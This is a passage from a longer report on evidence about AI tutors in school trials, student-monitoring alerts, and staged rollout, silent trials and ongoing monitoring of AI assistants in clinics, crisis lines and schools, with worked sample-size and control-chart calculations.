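Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most favourable of that year's large school trials. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini's "Guided Learning" feature in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

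Teachers closely directed these lessons. They set the objectives, wrote the prompts students started with, and put students in pairs at each device, with one typing while the other took notes and helped think. Afterwards, the class discussed what it had learned. Students mainly sought a direct answer in only 5% of conversations, weighted by length, and Gemini gave away a solution in only 2.1% of its messages.

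Scores rose by 0.258 SD (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), though the interval is wide enough that the true effect could be very small. Google equates the increase to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is large because students in poorer countries typically gain little in a year.

Google helped run the trial of its own product, but an outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini. A larger problem is that the gain may not have come from the AI alone. All the teachers received the same training, and many taught classes with and without Gemini, but only the Gemini classes got the carefully structured lessons. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical faults, support that few schools could expect in normal use. The trial is therefore good evidence that the whole package worked, but weaker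 evidence that the AI caused the gain.

Students with higher starting scores gained more: the benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each additional SD in starting score. If that relationship held across the class, a student who started one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

### A tutor that students seldom asked

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found a result close to that estimate for weaker students. The trial ran for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, among students who were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers.

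In a trial of Khanmigo, scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier research suggests that Khan Academy without AI would have produced about the same gain for the same hours of practice. Most of the comparison classes were using other practice software, so the trial didn't compare Khanmigo with no technology.

Oreopoulos and Low found that 96% of students tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. They also categorized the students' messages.

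| Kind of message | Share | Paraphrased example |
|---|---|---|
| A bare answer to the tutor's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Low effort | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

Clinicians in Kenya ignored the first version of AI Consult partly because they didn't know when they had made a mistake. Khan Academy students knew, because the website marked their answers, but they still didn't ask the AI tutor for help. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, and the share of sessions in which students wrote to it did not detectably change. Some students may not have known what to ask, and others probably wanted to get to the next question.

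Khan Academy's founder preferred a larger number. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, anchors on 0.14 SD, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. The calculation is legitimate. In the second year the average gain was 0.084 SD, but only 61% of the students in that average were still in the remedial sessions, because many had improved enough to leave:

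$$\frac{0.084}{0.61} \approx 0.14$$

This assumes that students stopped benefiting once they left. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 is too high. Either way, the estimate is for the whole programme of supervised practice, most of which involved no conversation with the AI.

### Lower grades at a US university

The University of Maryland built a study assistant on GPT-4o that used each course's materials to answer questions. According to Barshay (2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*), the provost wanted a study before giving the tool to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave it to the classes of 15 instructors chosen at random from 30, in a study of 2,379 students (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

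Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

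Too few students used the tutor for it to be a credible explanation of the whole effect. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came from these users, they would have lost an average of about 2.5 SD each (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to drop a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class.

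The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* adds that the findings held even for students who had access to the tool but never used it, so the tutor's answers are a less likely cause. The tool might have done harm in another way, for instance if seeing an official assistant on the course page made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their assignments. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. With only 15 instructors on each side, random assignment can easily leave one group with stricter graders or fewer online quizzes, and both main outcomes depend on such choices.

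So the trial probably isn't strong evidence that AI tutors lower grades. It is better evidence that students ignore a tutor they have no particular reason to open. Only two instructors finished the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. Of all requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university was still holding off on a wider release in October 2026. That seems right, because the trial found no benefit and no explanation for the apparent harm.

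### Why the trials disagree

The AI's ability to teach is probably not the main reason. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students from a wide range of subjects to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutoring, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an American test for graduate study. But those students sat down with a tutor as part of a study, while a thirteen-year-old in a remedial class can click past an AI tutor.

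Teachers can close much of that gap. In Sierra Leone, teachers decided when students would use the AI and what for, and 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours, whereas at Maryland students mostly decided for themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also supports a role for teachers. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, and scores, mostly from supervised pen-and-paper exams, rose by 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59). Barshay describes a mathematics tutor in Arizona for which teachers chose the problems. Half of the 6,000 students used it for at least two problems a week, which is high for school software. The study could not show that the tutor caused their better scores.

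However, getting students to open the tool isn't enough. In two experiments with a course assistant at a Chilean university, Gallegos found that encouraging students to adopt it did not raise their midterm scores. Later guidance on how to learn with it raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of passing the exam by 12 percentage points. More use could even be a bad sign, as it was for the Turkish students with GPT Base.

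The trials also measured different things. Mastering one session's topic is easier than improving on a broad test months later, so Tutor CoPilot's 4 points and Tennessee's 0.06 SD are hard to compare. Final grades usually include coursework, which students may have done with AI. The comparison groups differed too. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so ordinary lessons there may be easier to improve on than remedial sessions in Tennessee that already had practice software.

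Teacher involvement fits the results better than any other single explanation, but none of these trials varied it alone. The case for testing students without the AI is much stronger, because the Turkish experiment measured performance both with and without the AI and found opposite effects.

### From a student's text to the police

Monitoring software reads what students write on school-provided accounts and devices. Suppose a fifteen-year-old writes in a school document at nine in the evening that she wants to disappear. The software flags the phrase, and a reviewer at the company who has never met her decides whether to pass it on. A counsellor may call her in the next morning and perhaps phone her parents. If the danger looks immediate and nobody at the school answers, police may go to her home that night.

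The people who receive the alert have very different amounts of context. A counsellor may know that the girl is writing a short story for English. Her parents may learn something from the call that she had chosen not to tell them. A police officer at the door knows little beyond the alert and has to treat it as serious.

In 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported how many such alerts two American districts received from Gaggle, a large supplier of this software. Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 in ten months, or about four a day. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework.

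If the remaining third were all real concerns, Gaggle's alerts were right more often than the sepsis alerts at any of the four health systems that tested Epic's newer model. False alarms are as hard to avoid here as with sepsis, but a nurse can often dismiss one by looking at the patient, without the patient ever knowing, while a student has to explain private words to an adult with power over them. The AP reported that students in a Lawrence photography class were called to the office because the software had mistaken their pictures for nudity.

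In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Lawrence, a much smaller district, received more than ten times as many alerts a month. The two districts probably counted alerts at different stages, with Polk's figure covering only those serious enough to reach its safety staff.

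Some of the 72 children may be alive because of an alert. Others may have been taken from school or home for a psychiatric examination they did not need, which could make them less willing to tell an adult the next time they feel desperate. The total is hard to interpret because it does not separate these cases or count students in danger who wrote nothing that the software flagged.

Districts say the software has let staff reach students who might have hurt themselves, and that this is worth some false alarms and loss of privacy. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the AP that the product is meant to catch problems early, before they become a matter for the police. He was discussing a 13-year-old in Tennessee who was arrested over a joke the software had flagged, and he said the school had not used Gaggle as intended.

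Patterson's objection is partly fair, since the software did not make the arrest. But a company that sells alerts to schools can foresee that some schools will call the police, particularly where the law or district policy leaves staff little discretion over threats. The response to an alert can do more harm than the alert itself, as with the sepsis protocol in Nevada.

Monitoring students has known drawbacks. It could plausibly make them safer, but there is no good independent evidence that it does. Districts can point to individual students they helped, but they can't show what would have happened without monitoring, and a supplier's count of lives saved has the same weakness. Suicides and attacks are so rare that a trial would need a very large number of schools. Researchers would also have to check whether students were moving their conversations to personal phones, which the school can't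 monitor.

### The Los Angeles chatbot

A school can also lose an assistant for reasons unrelated to its answers. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, launched "Ed", a chatbot that answered questions from students and parents about topics such as grades and attendance. A small company, AllHere, had built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. Three months after the launch, AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district withdrew the chatbot.

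Students could still get the same information from teachers, school offices and the district's older websites, so the immediate harm was probably slight. But a former senior engineer at AllHere told The 74, an education news outlet, that the chatbot had shared students' personal information with other companies in ways that broke the district's rules. By then most of the people who could have explained how the system worked had left.

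A closer look at the finances of Ed's maker, AllHere, might have revealed the risk that the company would collapse, while testing Ed's answers would not have. However, in November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with misleading investors about those finances. The affair was still a problem for the district in June 2026, when Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who had championed Ed, resigned.

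## Introducing an assistant in stages

The Pittsburgh hospital switched to its new ordering software in six days, so any fault in the installation could reach every patient at once. A service can instead introduce an AI assistant in stages, starting with no real people and adding more only when the results so far justify it. Published proposals divide the process differently, but most roughly follow this order:

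| Stage | Who is exposed | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Nobody, if the records stay private | Accuracy, weak results for some groups, workable thresholds | Whether the data would have been ready in time | Good accuracy at the planned threshold, in every large group served |
| Simulation | Staff, away from live work | Confusing screens, missed errors | Behaviour on a busy day or after months of use | Staff can use the assistant, reject its advice and work without it |
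| Silent running | Nobody sees the output | Missing data, breakdowns, delays, number of alerts, live accuracy | How staff will react | Live accuracy close to earlier results, or a fault found, fixed and retested |
| Supervised pilot | A few staff and the people they serve | Disrupted work, common errors, workarounds | Rare harms, most effects on outcomes | No serious fault left open, and a fallback that staff have practised |
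| Randomised or stepped-wedge rollout | A growing share of the service | Effects on outcomes | Very rare harms, later changes | Enough benefit, and no harm above a limit set beforehand |
| General use | Everyone | Very rare harms, drift | What would have happened without the assistant | Continued use depends on monitoring |

The last column is mostly judgement. Each service should write its own version, with numbers, before a stage begins, because a team that has spent a year on an assistant will find it easy to call a disappointing result good enough.

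### Past cases and simulations

A team can begin by running the assistant on old records with known outcomes. This is cheap and safe, but *RISED* (2026), a proposed framework for testing before deployment, lists four ways a model with a good overall score can still fail. Its output may change when someone records the same facts differently, it may do worse for some groups, its results may depend heavily on the exact threshold, or the service may be unable to run it in practice. A hospital can check for the first problem by converting a laboratory result to another unit or changing a drug's brand name in the test records and seeing whether the advice changes.

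Old records are also more complete than live ones. By the time a researcher opens them, the doctor has finished the note and the laboratory has returned its results. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* cites missing or incomplete notes as a reason results on past cases may mislead. Its researchers therefore ran their sepsis software silently in two emergency departments in San Diego, drawing fresh data every hour.

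In a simulation, staff use the assistant on practice cases. The organisers can plant errors to see who catches them, and can turn the assistant off halfway through to see whether staff manage without it. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with software that reads cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. Seventeen research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the software's help and some without, in random order. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and the odds of a completely correct record were 1.45 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.08).

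Agreement between the staff improved far more. For the severity of current side effects, it rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet their accuracy in grading severity did not clearly change. People who start from the same draft tend to agree whether or not the draft is right, so a service should not take agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Gallifant and colleagues ran this experiment after their silent run. This order lets staff practise on errors the software actually makes.

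### What silent runs have caught

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model tested at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. It reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have a blockage that will need surgery. On past cases its AUC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, researchers recorded the model's predictions for new patients without showing those predictions to the clinical team. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, because the model labelled every kidney as blocked, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

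The team first suspected a change in the patients. The new infants were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The model was trained on JPEGs, but the new images were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. No test on the original images could have found this fault, because they were all JPEGs.

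By then the researchers had used the silent data to find the fault, so a good score on the same data proved little. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients, in which the AUC was 0.91 or 0.92 depending on the version. At the chosen threshold the model found at least 97% of the blocked kidneys, but it also flagged nearly half of the others. Kwong and colleagues also surveyed families, found that the families did not understand how doctors would use the model, and took this into account when designing the screen.

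Other silent runs have found a smaller decline. Gallifant and colleagues ran their software silently on 884 notes over three months in 2025. They measured its performance with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a score from 0 to 1. For current side effects, the software scored 0.92 on past notes and 0.72 in the silent run. The second score also covers the side effect's severity and whether the drug caused it, so the two are not fully comparable. But the software had also scored at least 0.92 on past notes for identifying the cause, so most of the fall is probably real. The researchers attribute it to changes in how doctors wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

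A silent run also tests the systems around the model. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running silent trials in pathology, which three institutions in New York and Munich have used. The software searches the laboratory's records for new eligible slides, submits each one to the model once, and logs the result or the failure. Staff can later add the result of the standard test for comparison. They can also use the log to see how many eligible cases the system found, how often the model failed to run, and how long each answer took. Response time matters because the model predicts a genetic mutation in lung tumours, and even an accurate prediction is useless if it arrives after the doctor has chosen the treatment. *STEP* reports that the software worked at all three sites, but not how often each kind of failure occurred.

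Some predictions, such as how long a patient will stay in hospital, are easy to check because researchers only have to wait for the patient to go home. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran silently for six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It predicted length of stay at admission for 1,052 admissions of children with heart conditions. The researchers totalled the results every month, which would make a gradual decline in performance visible.

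Many silent trials skip this check against what actually happened. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, far fewer verified the output against the clinical facts, and relatively few discussed how people would use the tool. In February 2026, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reported that no formal guidelines for silent trials existed, though an international group called CANAIRI is working on some. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals could also use the silent period to choose alert thresholds, check fairness for local patients and consult them.

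### What silent running cannot show

A silent trial can't show how staff will react to an assistant, because they never see its output. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software would easily have passed a silent trial, but its alerts hardly helped the dispatchers.

Hidden output can also raise an ethical problem, as with Penda's silent red alerts about a patient who later died. A service should decide in advance whether anyone will read silent alerts while there is still time to act, and what would justify showing them to staff. If researchers read the alerts and intervene, the trial's estimate becomes less reliable, but it is hard to defend allowing a preventable death to avoid that.

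The silent run is the best opportunity to measure the assistant's accuracy, because the assistant has not yet started to change the outcomes it predicts. Once staff can see a sepsis alert, they may treat the patient early enough to prevent sepsis, and the alert will then look like a false alarm.

### The supervised pilot

In a pilot, a few staff use the assistant with real people while someone watches closely, in order to find faults in how the assistant fits the work. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that a person approve each action, that the software have limited privileges, and that the hospital test its fallback beforehand. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a note-writing tool whose developers had scored its output against a rubric. Feedback from clinicians revealed a class of workflow problems that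 the scores had missed, and the developers fixed them by redesigning the controls for starting and managing a session. The tool also attributed one speaker's words to another, which the developers fixed just by rewriting its instructions.

The main guideline for this stage is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They consulted 151 experts from 18 countries and chose 27 items that a report of an early live study should include, 17 of them specific to AI. Researchers should state which version of the software they used, how they trained staff, at what point in the workflow the advice appeared, and who made the final decision. They should also report errors and their causes, changes to the workflow, why staff rejected advice, and how performance changed as staff gained experience.

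DECIDE-AI allows developers to modify the software during the pilot if they do so safely and report each change. Such changes would make the results of a large comparative trial hard to interpret, but making them is a large part of a pilot's purpose. The guideline also treats a comparison group as optional, because Vasey and colleagues don't expect small studies to establish whether a tool works. They left out staff trust in the software because there is no accepted way to measure it. This is a significant gap, though planting errors in training cases could partly fill it.

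Vasey and colleagues say that the checklist covers how a study is reported, and that following it doesn't prove the study's methods were sound.

### What a clean pilot leaves open

Suppose that reviewers find no harm in *n* cases. If the true rate of harm is *p*, and one case doesn't affect another, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it is the one at which that chance is 5%:

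$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of 100 cases finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%, or about 0.3% if the audit covers 1,000 cases. Showing that harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 cases would take 30,000 cases with no harm.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. That is a strong assumption, because Penda's review of AI Consult's first version conflicted with the review by Agweyu and colleagues.

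Pilots are useful mainly for finding common faults. A fault that occurs in 5% of cases has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a pilot of 60 cases, but one that occurs once in 2,000 cases has only a 14% chance of appearing in a pilot of 300.

Some harms are invisible in any single case. If 2.0% of patients do badly without an assistant and 2.5% do badly with it, a pilot of 400 patients should produce about ten bad outcomes instead of eight. Nobody would notice, and each of the ten would have a plausible explanation of its own. Only a comparison between large groups can detect such a rise. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real), the number of people needed in each group is

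$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0440}{0.005^2} \approx 13{,}800$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

This figure applies when the trial randomises each person separately. Services often randomise clinicians or sites instead, because a clinician can't easily forget the assistant's advice between one patient and the next. People who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by

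$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of people per clinician or site, and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation, the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians or sites. ρ is 0 if outcomes don't depend on which clinician someone sees, and 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome. With 100 patients per clinician and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, and the trial needs about 27,500 people in each group.

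Running the trial for longer may not be enough, because each clinician's patients count as at most 1/ρ independent people, or 100 in this example, however many there are. A trial would then need at least 138 clinicians in each group, and the Kenyan trial had 103 in total. If ρ were 0.001, 14 in each group could be enough, given enough patients. Because the number of clinicians needed depends so heavily on ρ, a service should estimate ρ from its own records before planning a trial.

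A pilot can test the workflow and catch common errors, but detecting uncommon harms requires exposing many more people to the assistant. A service that wants to detect them should keep a comparison group as it expands use.

### Rollout in random order

The simplest comparison gives the assistant to a random half of the clinicians or sites and keeps it from the others until the trial ends. A stepped-wedge rollout gives it to all of them eventually, but in random order. With 20 clinics in four groups, the schedule might look like this:

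| Clinics | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | May–Jun | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Without | With | With | With | With |
| Group B | Without | Without | With | With | With |
| Group C | Without | Without | Without | With | With |
| Group D | Without | Without | Without | Without | With |

In May and June, researchers can compare ten clinics that have the assistant with ten that don't. They can also compare each clinic's results before and after the switch. They have to adjust for the date because more clinics have the assistant as the year goes on. Otherwise, a bad flu season in September would make the assistant look worse, much as winter complicates the Pittsburgh figures.

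The design has three weaknesses. By September every clinic has the assistant, so the last two months have no comparison group. Clinics may need weeks to learn a new tool, so its early effect can look worse than its later one. And the service commits to installing the assistant everywhere before anyone knows whether it works. The service can reduce that risk by setting a stopping rule in advance and examining the results before each step. The rule has to account for these repeated looks, since each one is another chance for a false alarm.

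The multiplier given earlier is for trials in which each site stays in one group. A stepped-wedge trial needs a different calculation, and it may need fewer people when sites differ a lot, because each site is also compared with itself over time.

### When delay costs lives

Introducing an assistant in stages delays its benefits if it works. Suppose it would prevent one death per hospital per year, and a group of 20 hospitals introduces it over ten months. The average hospital waits about five months, so about eight more people die (20 × 5/12) than if every hospital started today. If the assistant instead causes one death per hospital per year, the same schedule prevents about eight deaths, and more if early results lead the hospitals to stop using it. Nobody knows in advance which is true. The kidney alerts are a reason not to assume the assistant will help, since they were accurate and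 changed treatment without clearly helping patients.

The figure of eight lives also depends on all 20 hospitals being able to start today. Usually they can't, because there are too few trainers and engineers to cover them all at once. If some hospitals have to wait anyway, drawing lots is a fair way to choose them, and it provides a comparison group without adding delay. If the keenest hospitals went first instead, the others would wait just as long, and the comparison would be much weaker because keen hospitals probably differ in other ways.

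Drawing lots is harder to defend when some hospitals need the assistant far more than others. In that case, the service could put the neediest five first, draw lots for the order within that group, then do the same for the next five. It can also shorten the earlier stages. A busy emergency department may learn in two weeks what would take a small clinic six months. In a 2023 review of software that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months.

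The case for skipping the comparison would be stronger if an assistant's benefit were so large and obvious that doctors could see it without statistics. No assistant tested so far in clinics, call rooms or schools has come close to showing such a benefit.

### Safety standards and staged proposals

England's health service has two safety standards for software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Care organisations need one too, and NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says the officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration. DCB0160 covers the whole life of a system, including maintenance and removal, according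 to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018).

A hospital can't rely on the manufacturer's assessment alone. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the hospital must assess the risks in its own setting, and that it may ask for the manufacturer's safety case. The safety case lists any precautions the manufacturer has left to the hospital. For an AI scribe, one might be that a doctor reads every draft before signing it. If the hospital doesn't give doctors time for this, the safety case depends on a check that may not happen.

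These standards assign responsibility for finding and controlling risks, but they do not set out a sequence of trials. NHS England acknowledges that they do not adequately cover AI or ambient voice technology. Participants in its 11 focus groups in 2025 wanted the standards to be mandatory, with stronger monitoring after installation. Health organisations need only "have regard to" them, though new legal powers would allow future versions to bind the organisations and their suppliers. A public consultation on revising the standards closed in September 2026.

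Several recent proposals set out a sequence. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes four phases: validation, silent running, a prospective evaluation that could use a stepped-wedge design, and monitoring. Moving to the next phase requires criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure and a record of unresolved risks. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six stages, including a test at other hospitals before silent running and a randomised trial before general use. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on women's reproductive health, adds that the service should suspend the assistant when the data it needs are unavailable or its performance falls outside set limits.

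The proposals agree on most points, but expert agreement doesn't show that they work. There is good evidence that silent runs find faults that tests on past cases miss, and that accurate tools can fail to improve outcomes. The sample sizes are calculated, but the number and length of the stages and the standard for passing each one are matters of judgement. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs or is overseen after development, and caution against treating their findings as validated standards.

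The 2023 review of deterioration software comes closest to testing staging itself. All the groups that reported lower hospital mortality had run a small-scale trial, for about ten months on average, and three-quarters had also run the software silently. This is only an association. Organisations that run trials may also be better at other things, and those that don't measure outcomes can't report an improvement.

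### A crisis line

A crisis line can test the assistant on past conversations if the people who had them agreed to this. It usually won't know the outcomes of those conversations, so it will have to compare the software's judgement with that of experienced counsellors. The test can then show only whether the software agrees with them. Simulation is easier, because many lines already train counsellors with simulated callers. The line could include some bad suggestions in the simulations and see which counsellors send them.

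Silent running is harder to justify on a helpline than in a clinic. If software that ranks the queue silently rates the fortieth person waiting as the highest risk, that person could die because staff never saw the rating. The helpline could instead replay finished conversations to the software message by message, which tests almost everything except how it handles live traffic. Alternatively, a supervisor could see only the most extreme warnings and act on them.

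In the pilot, a few experienced counsellors could use the assistant on quiet shifts while a supervisor reads along. The line should tell the people who contact it about the software and count how many leave mid-conversation, since that may be the only sign that a reply went wrong.

Suicide is much too rare to be the outcome of a trial on most lines, but giving up in the queue is common. If 30% of people leave before a counsellor answers, detecting a fall to 25% takes about 1,250 people per group. The trial would need to randomise centres with separate queues rather than individuals. Within a shared queue, a counsellor who finishes one conversation sooner can answer the next person, whichever group that person is in, so the comparison group would benefit too. With 500 contacts per centre and a correlation within centres (ρ) of 0.01, randomising centres takes about 7,500 people, or 15 centres,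 in each group. A single crisis line may not have that many centres, but the 988 network does.

### A school

An AI tutor can't run silently, because it does nothing until a student writes to it. Teachers can partly replace a silent trial by typing in messages from past students, including wrong answers and requests for the solution, and checking the replies. Software that monitors students' writing can run silently, but it raises the same problem as the crisis line's queue. A school can't reasonably leave a hidden alert about a suicidal child unread until the end of term, so somebody qualified should review the alerts every day.

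In a pilot, one or two classes could use the tutor, with parents' knowledge, and then take a test without it. The test is the most important part because practice scores can be misleading, as they were in Turkey. The pilot can show whether students open the tutor and what they ask it, but two classes are too few to show whether students learn more with it.

Detecting a gain of 0.25 SD takes about 250 students per group when the trial randomises them individually. Students in the same class have the same teacher and often similar backgrounds, so ρ is much higher for test scores than for most medical outcomes. With 25 students in a class and a ρ of 0.15, the multiplier is 4.6, and each group needs about 46 classes. The trial in Sierra Leone had about 24 classes per group, which helps explain why its result was imprecise. Adjusting for students' earlier scores can considerably reduce the number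 of classes needed.

A district that wants the tutor everywhere could introduce it at a random set of schools each term. Researchers would have to compare schools within the same term, because students learn more as the year goes on with or without a tutor. Students at all the schools would also need to take the same test, without AI, at the end of every term.

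## Monitoring an assistant in use

An assistant that passed every stage of its rollout can still drift. The paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes every such model as having an expiry date, usually unstated. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

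*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes the developer responsible for tracking drift and system stability, and the organisation using the tool responsible for checking whether it is safe in the local workflow. According to the paper, complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring on their own. For example, a patient has no way to know that a sentence is missing from their note, so they can't complain about it.

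### Five layers

A service can watch the data coming in, the assistant's output, what staff do with it, what happens to the people served, and burdens elsewhere in the service. A fault shows up in some of these sooner than in others. The change of image format that ruined the kidney model in Toronto would have appeared in the incoming data on the first day, but in patients' outcomes only months later.

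No single layer of monitoring is enough. Okunola points out in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that tracking inputs and outputs can miss clinically important changes, while tracking outcomes requires reliable information, which may not be available. Dolin and colleagues propose testing separately for a change in the data and a drop in performance. For example, a clinic that takes on a nursing home will see older patients, but its assistant may still perform well.

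The table gives one possible indicator per layer for a clinic with a sepsis warning, a crisis line with software that suggests replies, and a school with an AI tutor.

| Layer | Clinic | Crisis line | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data coming in | Share of patients with a full set of vital signs when the model runs | Share of conversations in a language the software was tested in | Share of sessions in which the tutor has the current lesson's material |
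| Output | Alerts per 100 patients | Share of sampled suggestions that reviewers call unsafe | Share of replies that give away the answer |
| What staff do | Override rate | Share of suggestions sent unedited | Share of lessons in which the teacher has to correct the tutor |
| Outcomes | Unplanned hospital admissions within a week | Share of people who leave mid-conversation | Scores on a monthly test without AI |
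| Balancing measure | Antibiotics given to patients who turn out to have no infection | Waiting time for the next person | Teaching time lost to technical problems |

Published studies rarely report the third layer, what staff do, but a service can collect this information easily. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a feedback form on which clinicians agree or disagree with the output, correct it, give a reason for uncertainty, flag a poor image and record what they did next. Even a short form adds work if it appears for every case, so a busy service might show it for one case in 20.

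The platform also reports performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and how the image was taken. Averages can hide a fault that affects one group, but figures for small groups are noisy. If a group receives 10 alerts a week and its usual override rate is 40%, the weekly rate could fall almost anywhere between 0% and 86% by chance alone. Over three months and 130 alerts, that range narrows to about 27% to 53%. A service therefore has to review figures for small groups quarterly and rely on individual case review to catch anything urgent. Crisis lines, where many people are anonymous, may have to compare results by language, time of day, or use of text or chat instead.

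### A control chart for overrides

Weekly figures go up and down even when nothing has changed. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, plots a measure over time against limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the chart as a repeated statistical test that raises an alarm the first time the measure crosses a limit.

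Suppose clinicians usually override 40% of a clinic's alerts and receive 200 alerts a week. The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the average:

$$0.40 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200}} \approx 0.40 \pm 0.10$$

Ordinary weeks should fall between about 30% and 50%, so a week at 47% needs no explanation, but a week at 55% should be investigated. The investigation can start with the quickest checks: whether a data feed has broken, whether the supplier has changed the software, and whether new staff have started.

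Limits this wide give a false alarm about once in 370 weeks on one chart, but a service with 20 charts covering several measures and groups should expect one about every four months. Wide limits are also slow to reveal small changes. If the true override rate rose to 45% and stayed there, the chart would take three or four months on average to raise an alarm. An additional rule helps, such as investigating after eight weeks in a row above the average. Such a run would happen by chance in only about one stretch of eight weeks in 256, and the rule would catch the rise to 45% within eight weeks about half the time.

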